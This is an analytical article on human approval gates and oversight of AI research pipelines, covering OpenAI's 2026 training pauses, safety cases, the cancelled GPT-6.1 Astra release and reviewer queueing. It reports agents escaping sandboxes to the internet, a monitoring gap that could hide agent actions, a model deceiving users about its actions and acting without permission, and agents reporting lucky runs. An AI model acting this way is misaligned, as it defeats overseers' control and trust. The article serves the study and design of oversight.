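|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on models intended for deployment | Hugging Face attack | Safer research environments and wider monitoring | Attempts to break the new security | Two weeks |
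| Its largest planned RL run | Same attack, and Astra's possible cyber capabilities | More evidence of alignment and working safeguards | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Until 28 August |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet in September | Closed security gaps | Agents trying to escape | 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards | Comparison with GPT-6 Astra | Release cancelled |

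The held run was the closest to an experiment-launch gate, because OpenAI hadn't started it. OpenAI announced the hold in August and said it would first assess the model's behaviour in smaller-scale training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the condition as "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model does what its developers intend. In its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said the run restarted on 28 August. "More evidence" is not a clear threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the evidence had improved enough by then or OpenAI had settled for less.

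According to Help Net Security, OpenAI assessed smaller workloads individually before letting them resume, and moved safety and alignment work to the secured environments first. A significant number of workloads were still waiting in mid-August.

OpenAI's monitoring software is also meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If an alert indicates a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before the Challenger launch, because doubt is enough to stop the work. Even if everyone meets the targets, an agent could still run for up to an hour after the software detects a problem.

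The September pause was shorter and ended with a more specific test. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes (the isolated spaces where agents run), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI barred internet access during training.

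This is better evidence than a promise to be careful, because the test could fail and at first did. But it doesn't show that the repaired system is secure. OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. There may still be routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would see. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

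OpenAI took 11 days to decide on the restart and disclosed it on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Outsiders who thought 11 days was too short could therefore object only after the restart.

### Safety cases as a launch gate

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed a gate that would apply before anything went wrong. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which OpenAI defines as a comprehensive, structured and evidence-based argument about risk, of the kind other safety-critical industries use. For a training run, a safety case might argue, with test results for each claim, that the model can't reach the internet and that staff would notice if it tried. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability makes a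 model's behaviour harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each review the safety case, and any of them could veto the run.

Giving each reviewer a veto reduces the chance of approving a dangerous run but raises the chance of blocking a safe one. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 60 percent chance of noticing that a run is dangerous. The chance that all three miss the danger is 0.4³, or about 6 percent. If each would also wrongly block a safe run 10 percent of the time, together they would block about 27 percent of safe runs. In practice their judgments wouldn't be independent, because they would work for the same company and read the same safety case. If the training team leaves a problem out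 of it, as the contractors left the O-rings out of Challenger's certificates, all three may miss the problem.

OpenAI wants the senior managers in charge of a run to answer for its safety case and for any incidents, including in their performance reviews. This addresses a problem seen at drug companies, where bonuses reward staff for moving a project to the next phase. It also means a research lead may review a run he or she is responsible for. The head of safety and the chief scientist are better placed to refuse approval, provided they don't depend on the run's success in the same way.

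Some of the proposed controls would take effect without a manager's decision. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes thresholds that would block a run if the model too often recognised that it was being tested, presumably because a model may behave better when it knows this. Runs would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. In August, by contrast, OpenAI relied on staff to decide to pause.

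OpenAI also recommends that developers be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, such as in training data or to score another model's answers. Without such a record, developers could stop the faulty run and still leave its effects in later models, much as an uncaught error in one automated study can carry over into the next.

By November, OpenAI was enforcing part of this in software. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research workload in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. A service called Control Room checks whether each job may continue to use a model, and if the service fails, it denies all requests. OpenAI's researchers run so many experiments that one safety case probably covers many jobs. If so, the important human decision is whether a new job falls under an existing approval.

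### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

September's guidelines covered only RL training, not decisions about releasing a model. In the same week, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken, and it more often went ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

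Comparing a model with its predecessor gives a reviewer a clearer criterion than "more evidence of alignment". But if each new model only has to match the last one, a fault in the first becomes acceptable in all the others, much as O-ring damage on one shuttle flight became the baseline for the next. OpenAI would also need the same minimum standard for every model.

The Preparedness Framework's thresholds alone would not have caught this problem, because they measure what a model can do, while GPT-6.1 Astra's failures concerned honesty and respect for limits. A modest increase in capability could make such failures more dangerous without crossing a threshold.

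The decision was also easier than many adoption decisions. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers already had a recent model, and OpenAI kept the base model for further training. In Cooper's Stage-Gate system, this counts as sending a project back rather than killing it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. Nobody outside the company can say whether stopping was a mistake, since the public never used the model.

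OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a more regular sequence of gates. The company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Internal deployment matters because employees use the model for practical work, with more access than it had in training, before any customer sees it. OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so some may never reach the group.

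### Rivals and the decision to pause

In February, Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, dropping a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*) and Transformer (*The end of voluntary pauses*) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

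In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a reason that fits this change. According to The Next Web's summary, a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads. Anthropic instead called for a way to let several laboratories in several countries slow down or pause together and verify that the others had done so.

The argument against pausing alone is strongest for a long pause. If a careful company stopped for a year and its rivals didn't, a less careful one might build the dangerous system first. But a pause hurts a company most when a rival is close behind, which is when Anthropic's policy no longer requires one. The company also has to judge its own lead, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

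OpenAI has had a similar exception since 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to respond if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI could then adjust its requirements, provided the overall risk didn't increase.

Both companies nevertheless stopped work in 2026 without an agreement with their rivals. The Greek outlet InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents, which would make it the year's only known training pause that didn't follow a failure.

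These cases show that a company can pause for a few weeks in a competitive market, but not that one would pause for a year. OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Its figures for August suggest that moving researchers to other work can make a pause less damaging, at least when the restriction covers only one class of model.

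A rival's behaviour can also make it easier for a lab to stop. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic hold back its next large models until the end of the year unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up. Each company would then have less reason to fear losing the lead by waiting.

At the end of November, OpenAI proposed a more formal system of common standards, under which a company would have to prove that it had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a set level of capability. OpenAI prefers to measure capability with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom. Outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has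 published, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

A few outside organisations now have some access. In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest RL run, the kind of run OpenAI had held back in August. The assessors will report their findings, but OpenAI still decides whether to continue.

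The four assessors have narrower access than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Anthropic has planned a similar programme, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Access to Slack matters because staff may raise doubts there that never reach a safety case, and Anthropic used Slack as one of the sources for its own index.

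## How much delay gates add

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks. An ordinary gate in a research pipeline delays work by minutes or hours, and whether that matters depends mostly on how long the work takes.

The delay at a gate consists of waiting time, before the reviewer starts, and review time, when the reviewer reads the material and decides. The project is paused during both, but only review time takes up the reviewer's attention.

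A full run of HLER's first version, which had two gates, took 20 to 25 minutes, according to Zhu and Wang. If a 25-minute run had three gates, like HLER's later version, and each took two hours from request to answer, the run would take about 6.4 hours, or 15 times as long. Two such gates would add four hours to a three-day training run, less than 6 percent. Even if someone picked up each of the three requests in the short run immediately and read for ten minutes, that run would take 55 minutes, more than twice as long as without the gates.

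Many pipelines fall between these extremes. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), the median run in a sample of ten took 22.4 hours from the first agent to the last, but the agents' total working time had a median of only about 7 hours. Much of the elapsed time was spent waiting between agents. Three two-hour gates would add 27 percent to the median elapsed time.

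Two hours is optimistic for a pipeline that runs day and night. A reviewer who works from nine to five on weekdays is at the desk for 40 of the week's 168 hours. Even if they answer instantly during those hours, a request that arrives at a random moment waits about 15 hours on average, mostly because of weekends. A single wait of that length adds 21 percent to a three-day run. Short stages are less affected, because after the reviewer approves the first request at 9 a.m., the next one arrives minutes later, while the reviewer is still there.

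### Auto-RecSys: two gates in a cycle of several days

*Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that Meta researchers built to improve recommendation models, which predict what a user will want to see or click on. Its stages are long, and one research cycle, from idea through code, validation and training to analysis, often takes three to seven days.

The system keeps a separate record of each idea's progress in storage that every server can reach, so if an agent's session ends during training, another agent can continue the work on a different server. Language-model agents plan and diagnose, while fixed scripts update the records and run the validation checks. For each model, the system keeps a "playbook", a text file that lists the commands and settings that worked and the errors to avoid. Several ideas advance at the same time, each at its own stage.

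The design description lists four points of human approval: idea selection, code review, training submission and results review. The evaluation describes only two, idea selection and implementation review. After those, the system submits the job, monitors it, recovers from failures and analyses the results. The two approvals correspond roughly to the problem-choice and experiment-launch gates of the lung-scan project.

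The team estimates that with two checkpoints, the hands-on effort for an idea fell from "hours to days" to minutes, and the attention one idea used to need now covers more than a dozen. It gives no timing records, doesn't say how many ideas or researchers the estimate covers, and doesn't compare the quality of the ideas before and after. Training takes as long as before, so the team argues that human effort is a better measure of the system than total cycle time.

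Because several ideas run in parallel, a wait at a gate holds up less work than it would in a pipeline with one project, since other ideas can use the machines while one waits for approval. The gate delays that idea without reducing total output, as long as the reviewer keeps up with requests.

In the fully autonomous mode, the system skips both checkpoints, and people only select ideas and respond when the system reports a problem it can't solve. If each checkpoint took two hours, skipping them would shorten a cycle of three to seven days by 2 to 6 percent, so the mode mainly saves people's attention. The team warns that the system may also waste training resources on weaker ideas, and prefers this mode only when the playbook is mature and the ideas are low-risk.

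The evidence on maturity comes from 31 iterations on one model. The team counted the steps each iteration spent recovering from operational failures, such as a job submitted with the wrong hardware settings. The average fell from 4.0 in the earliest iterations to 1.3 in iterations 5 to 20. The underlying model changed at iteration 21, and five iterations in a row needed repairs. From iteration 26 on, the average was 0.5, and five of the six iterations needed none. A team that had dropped its gates at iteration 20 because the playbook looked mature would have had none when the system became unreliable again.

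The count also doesn't show whether an idea was worth testing. After the model changed, the agent retested ideas that had worked on the old version. Six in a row failed before it concluded that the new version already captured the signals those ideas supplied. A reviewer at idea selection might have reached that conclusion after two or three failures, though the team doesn't say whether a person had approved these tests.

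### When requests form a queue

The reviewer's spare capacity determines how long a request waits. Suppose one reviewer can make 4 decisions an hour, so that each takes 15 minutes on average. If requests arrive at random and decision times vary randomly around their average, queueing theory gives a simple formula:

mean time at the gate = 1 / (decision rate − arrival rate)

In such a queue, if the reviewer is busy for a share ρ (rho) of the time, the average number of requests at the gate, including the one under review, is ρ/(1 − ρ). This number also equals the arrival rate times the average time each request spends at the gate. With 3.6 arrivals an hour, the reviewer is busy 90 percent of the time, so there are 9 requests at the gate on average, and each spends an average of 9/3.6 = 2.5 hours there.

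| Requests per hour | Reviewer busy | Mean time at the gate | Of which waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.5 hours | 15 minutes |
| 3 | 75% | 1 hour | 45 minutes |
| 3.6 | 90% | 2.5 hours | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 3.9 | 97.5% | 10 hours | 9 hours 45 minutes |
| 4 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Going from 3.6 to 3.9 requests an hour adds 8 percent to the work and quadruples the delay. When a reviewer is busy 90 percent of the day, delays are already close to becoming unmanageable, though a manager may think there is room for a little more.

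Careful reading also adds more delay when the gate is busy. If the reviewer spends 16 minutes on each decision instead of 15, the mean time at the gate rises from 30 to 34 minutes when 2 requests arrive per hour, and from 2.5 to 6.7 hours when 3.6 arrive. *Queue & AI* (2026) models the same effect in a human team that checks AI drafts, where each minute spent on one draft delays every task behind it. These delays give a busy reviewer a strong reason to skim.

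*Queue & AI* also shows that AI can reduce the average human time per task and still lengthen the average wait. This can happen, for example, when task lengths are uneven. If two tasks arrive per hour and each takes a person exactly 20 minutes, the average wait is 20 minutes. With AI help, nine tasks in ten need a 5-minute check, and the tenth has an error that takes two hours to fix. The average human time falls to 16.5 minutes, but the average wait rises to 54 minutes because tasks that arrive during a two-hour fix have to wait.

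These formulas give long-run averages for a reviewer who is always present. Real waits can be longer, because people go home and pipelines tend to deliver results in bursts, such as when several overnight runs finish together. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, uses the multi-reviewer version of the formula and adds a test of whether the wait is acceptable. If the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone could easily undo the action, asking a person is too slow to offer any protection.

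### The ceiling on speed-up

Gates also limit how much automation can speed up a project. Suppose human decisions, including the time spent waiting for them, take 10 percent of a research cycle. If automation makes the other 90 percent ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks to 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its old length, which is 5.3 times as fast. If the other 90 percent becomes a hundred times as fast, the whole cycle becomes 9.2 times as fast, and if it takes no time, the cycle becomes ten times as fast. In general, if human decisions take a share h of the cycle and everything else speeds up by a factor of s, the overall speed-up is 1/(h + (1 − h)/s), which cannot exceed 1/h.

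Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, which originally described programs that can only partly run in parallel. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI-assisted work, treating the novel part of a task as the part that AI can't speed up. The law explains why gates that nobody minded can start to seem slow. In the example, decisions grow from 10 percent of the cycle to 53 percent when the agents become ten times faster, even though the reviewers work as fast as before.

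The tenfold ceiling applies when extra machine work can't make up for scarce human decisions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more general limit for a research economy with unlimited computing power. If people do a share 1 − α of the tasks, the economy can produce at most L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) of research, where L is the amount of human labour and σ (sigma) measures how easily one kind of work replaces another. If people do 10 percent of the tasks, the limit is again ten times L when σ is zero, meaning no kind of work can replace another, and a hundred times L when σ is 0.5. In the lung-scan project, a team might run two methods and compare them instead of having a person choose between them, but extra runs can't replace the decision to send out patient data.

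A team can exceed the limit on a single project by running many projects at once, until its reviewers have no more time. A pipeline with 25-minute runs and three gates per run would complete about 57 runs a day if it worked around the clock without waiting, and it would request about 170 decisions. At 15 minutes each, those decisions would take reviewers about 43 hours.

### Code review at double the load

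A software company went through something similar when its developers started using AI to write code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before the team merges it.

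By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI increased output by a factor of 1.46. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

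Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of careful reviews per person hardly changed. Total volume tripled and the share with a written comment roughly halved, so the number of reviews with comments grew about 1.7 times, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout. Most of the extra load became approvals without comment, which roughly doubled per reviewer, and many pull requests got no human review.

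The queue formula predicts an endless wait for an overloaded gate, but the company avoided this by sending less work through the gate. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written review took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The corresponding figure for all pull requests peaked at about 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped careful review, not because the bottleneck had cleared.

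Quality didn't visibly suffer. The merge rate slipped only from 91 to 85 percent, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Perhaps many of the lost reviews had been catching little. But a merge rate is a poor measure of quality when reviewers have become more lenient, and counting reversals misses code that will be hard to maintain and defects that nobody has noticed yet. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025), a summary of a research programme on software delivery, reports a less benign effect, with AI raising throughput but often at the expense of stability.

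Developers of AI software show a similar decline in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 points lower for pull requests with such signs, but that gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. That group already skipped about half its reviews before coding agents were in use, so habit explains part of the low rate.

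In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and interviews suggest that rising volume pushed people towards it. This help can raise review capacity if it shortens the reading without replacing the reviewer's judgment, but if AI approves changes alone, there is no longer a human gate.

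A team running a research pipeline can't judge its review capacity from the number of approvals. A reviewer who receives twice as many requests may approve twice as many without examining any more of them. The pipeline's records would show no delay and no failures, and research usually has no equivalent of a reverted pull request to reveal the errors later.

### External approval of software changes

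Some software organisations require a change advisory board or senior manager outside the team to approve significant changes. The best-known evidence against such gates comes from DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), a survey of how organisations deliver software. Respondents whose organisations required this approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. *Accelerate* found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that more approvals lead teams to release larger batches less often, which probably makes each release riskier.

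These findings are correlations from a survey, and some of the causation may run the other way. DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so troubled organisations would have more of them even if approvals did no harm. The performance measure also rewards speed, which any approval reduces. The lack of a reduction in failures is more telling, since the board exists to prevent them.

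Many boards seem to reject very few changes. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a review of financial firms in which the boards approved over 90 percent of major changes, and some had rejected none in 2019. A high approval rate can result from careful preparation, as with the FDA's reviews of first trials. But if the boards were deterring bad changes, there should be fewer failures, and the survey found no sign of that.

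DORA's *Streamlining change approval* advises teams to have colleagues review each other's changes during development, let automated tests catch what they can, and save extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. It warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications, and advises organisations to measure how long changes wait for approval. Respondents who understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be among the best performers.

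Research teams can adopt most of this at the experiment-launch gate, where a colleague who knows the project will usually decide faster and better than a distant committee. It works less well where the team's own interests could bias the decision, as at Thiokol before the Challenger launch, or where the step is irreversible.

### Shortening the wait

Adding a reviewer greatly reduces delay when the existing reviewer is near capacity. If 3.6 requests arrive per hour and one reviewer can decide 4 per hour, the mean time at the gate is 2.5 hours. A second, equally fast reviewer who takes requests from the same queue cuts it to 19 minutes. With separate queues of 1.8 requests per hour each, the mean would be 27 minutes, because one reviewer can sit idle while the other has a backlog. The second reviewer means paying another salary when each reviewer is busy only 45 percent of the time, and the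 new reviewer must know enough to judge the work. Two reviewers may also apply different standards, as the NeurIPS committees did.

Batching review requests saves the reviewer time but delays the project. Suppose a reviewer needs 5 minutes to get back into the subject and 10 minutes to read each request. Twelve requests take three hours if reviewed separately, but 2 hours and 5 minutes in one session. With one session a day, a request that arrives at a random time waits 12 hours on average. One such wait adds 17 percent to a three-day training run, while a 25-minute run with three gates would need three sessions and finish on the third day.

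Batching works particularly well for choosing problems because the reviewer can compare the proposals. It does more harm if teams respond by putting several changes into one request, as the software survey suggests they do. If a combined change to the data, the model and the training settings makes the lung-scan classifier worse, nobody can tell which part was responsible without running more experiments.

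Letting requests proceed by default after a deadline limits the wait, as the FDA's 30-day rule does for first trials. But when requests arrive faster than the reviewer can decide them, some proceed without review. If 6 requests arrive per hour and the reviewer can decide 4, at least a third go ahead unread, and which ones depends on the backlog.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes the opposite rule, a fixed cap on review time. An institution might allow its examiners 100 hours of review a week and keep the remaining work in the queue. This protects the quality of each review and makes overload visible as a growing backlog. If submissions need 120 hours a week, the backlog grows by 20 hours each week, and after ten weeks a new submission waits about two weeks. Somebody then has to hire reviewers or submit less work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar limit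 on the load per reviewer. Above that limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The paper also suggests adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, to check whether they are still paying attention.

Continuing at risk removes the wait only if the gate decision is yes. If the decision takes 12 hours and the next stage takes at least that long, a yes saves 12 hours. A team gains if the expected time saved is worth more than the chance of a no multiplied by the cost of the stage.

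| Chance of a no | Cost of the next stage | Expected waste | Average time saved | Cost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5,000 | $500 | 10.8 hours | $46 |
| 50% | $5,000 | $2,500 | 6 hours | $417 |
| 10% | $5 million | $500,000 | 10.8 hours | $46,000 |

The first case is a good price for most teams, while the last makes sense only for a very urgent project. The table assumes that a rejection wastes the full cost of the stage. If the stage takes 72 hours and the team stops it as soon as the rejection arrives, the team loses only a sixth of that cost, and the price in the first case falls to about $8 per hour saved.

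In a pipeline such as Auto-RecSys, the agent could write the code while a person is still considering the idea, since writing it takes minutes of computing, and then wait for the person's decision before starting days of training. Drug companies take a larger risk of the same kind when they prepare for the second half of a merged trial before they know whether it will happen.

The calculation applies only to steps the team can undo, and it leaves out some risks. The reviewer may hesitate to say no once work is under way, for the same reason that past spending makes drug projects hard to stop. The risk of rejection also grows with each undecided gate an agent passes. If the chance of rejection is 10 percent at each gate, the chance of at least one rejection across three gates is 27 percent.

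Teams can also limit gates to work above a certain computing cost. Suppose a pipeline launches 100 jobs, and 90 cost $10 each while 10 cost $2,000 each. A gate for jobs above $1,000 would cover a tenth of the jobs and 96 percent of the spending. If this cuts the reviewer's load from 3.9 requests an hour to 0.39, the mean time at the gate falls from 10 hours to 17 minutes.

A threshold based on cost misses mistakes that cost little, though. Sending patients' scans to an outside service costs almost nothing, and an agent could split an expensive job into parts that each fall below the limit. Cheap runs also let an agent try many variations and report the lucky one, as the agents in InnovationEval did. Li and colleagues at Meta suggest a broader rule for a future version of Auto-RecSys. Cheap decisions in which the system is confident would go ahead automatically, while a person would still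 review new or high-impact ones, such as the first experiment on an unfamiliar model. People would have fewer decisions to review but would still check the expensive steps. Like SmartPause, the rule depends on the system's confidence being accurate, which the team hasn't tested.

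## How many gates, and where to put them

The cases so far have between zero and eight human gates, and they differ in who decides and what happens when the decision is no.

| Case | Gates | Where | Who decides | If nobody answers | What a no costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 0 in a run | Nowhere | Automatic criteria and language models | The run continues | Nobody can say no during a run |
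| FARS | 1 | Before posting a paper | Someone on the team | Not stated | A finished paper, about $1,120 |
| Auto-RecSys | 2 | Idea selection, implementation review | Researchers | Not stated | An idea and its code, before days of training |
| HLER | 3 | Question, identification, publication | A researcher | Not stated | At most one run, about $1 of model use |
| AutoResearchClaw, Gate-Only | 3 | Literature screening, experiment design, final check | A script in place of an expert | Never arose | At most one run, $3 to $15 |
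| Paper Pilot | 8 | From scope to final release | The manuscript's owner | The work waits | Redrafting |
| Drug company | 1 before each phase | Between trial phases | Company managers | The project waits | Past spending, and perhaps a working drug |
| FDA, first human trial | 1 | Before the trial | FDA | The trial may start after 30 days | A delay, usually under a year |
| Space shuttle | 4 levels of review | Before each flight | Contractors, then NASA managers | The launch waits | Hours for warmer weather, years for a new joint |
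| OpenAI training, 2026 | Varies | Before and during runs, before release | OpenAI's managers | Agent jobs without an approved safety case can't run | Days or weeks, or a cancelled release |

The number of gates has little to do with the stakes. HLER has three for a run that costs about a dollar, while the FDA has one before a drug's first use in humans. AutoResearchClaw's papers scored best with input at six points, but that input came from scripts and included detailed advice, so other teams can't just copy the number six. They can do better by working out what each gate is worth.

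### What one gate is worth

A gate saves money when a project has a flaw, the reviewer notices it, and stopping avoids later work. On average, then:

value of a gate = chance of a flaw × chance the reviewer catches it × cost avoided − cost of the review

Suppose 30 percent of a pipeline's experiment plans have a fatal flaw, a reviewer catches 70 percent of those, and each plan that goes ahead leads to $800 of further work. The gate then saves an average of 0.3 × 0.7 × $800 = $168 per plan. If each review takes $50 of the reviewer's time, the gate saves more than three times what it costs.

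Late in the run, when only $100 of work is left, the same review saves $21, which is less than it costs. A late gate is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm from the adoption of bad results. With these numbers, that harm has to exceed about $138 per flawed result for the gate to save money overall. The harm from a classifier that misses tumours easily exceeds that, but the harm from a short paper that almost nobody reads may not.

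The catch rate matters as much as the money. If the reviewer sees so many plans that the catch rate falls to 20 percent, the early gate saves $48, which is less than the $50 review costs. Adding gates can therefore make the existing ones cost more than they save.

A reviewer usually knows more later in a run, but stopping the run then saves less. The table keeps the 30 percent flaw rate, and its other figures are invented.

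| Gate | Chance of catching the flaw | Later work avoided | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem choice | 10% | $1,000 | $30 |
| Experiment launch | 70% | $800 | $168 |
| After the results | 90% | $100 | $27 |

The best place for a single gate is the last point before a large expense, provided the flaw is already visible there. A leak of test patients into the training data shows up in the code, so the launch gate can catch it. Catching a worthless question requires a problem-choice gate, which can be cheap because reading a few short proposals might cost $10 in staff time instead of $50. HLER's formula for dividing oversight effort can't be used for this comparison because it has no term for the cost of later work.

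The rule also applies to repeated reviews. After one review with a 70 percent catch rate, 9 flawed plans and 70 sound ones remain from every original 100, so the flaw rate is about 11 percent. A second, equally good review of the same plans saves $64 per plan, slightly more than it costs. A third saves $21, less than it costs. These savings estimates are generous, since two people who read the same summary tend to miss the same flaws. Several gates make more sense at different stages, where new flaws have had a chance to arise.

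The formula leaves out the loss from stopping sound projects. If the reviewer also ends 5 percent of them, and each would have been worth $2,000, the gate loses 0.7 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $70 per plan, and the early gate's net value drops from $118 to $48. At 10 percent, the pipeline would do better without the gate. Sending a sound plan back for changes costs much less than ending it, which is a reason to give reviewers that option.

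### Attention falls as approvals multiply

The best recent evidence on catch rates comes from coding agents, which ask permission before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that these requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving."

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people refuse dangerous permission requests. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

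At these catch rates, the gate that saved $168 would save $41 early in a session and $12 later. But a click costs far less than a $50 review, and someone who spends half an hour on an experiment plan should notice more than someone glancing at a command.

Fatigue explains only part of the result, because five out of six testers missed the danger even at the start. They were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have cared less than a developer would. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have clicked faster than the others from the beginning. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it was testing its own product, and it used the result to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check. That check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, but the comparison doesn't include how often it would block harmless ones.

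In Anthropic's usage data, users approve 97 percent of permission requests for single actions but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans. A plan also contains more that a person might want to change, and a rejection may only mean "revise this". Either way, people make a real decision far more often when asked about a whole plan than about one command. For a research pipeline, this favours one gate on the experiment plan over a permission request for each file the agent edits.

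People who face too many gates also switch them off. Among active users of Claude Code's command-line version, 49.5 percent had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle users' files, weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

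One experiment doesn't fit the simple idea that fewer requests mean better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank records to help with a travel budget.

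| Who decided | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person's own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

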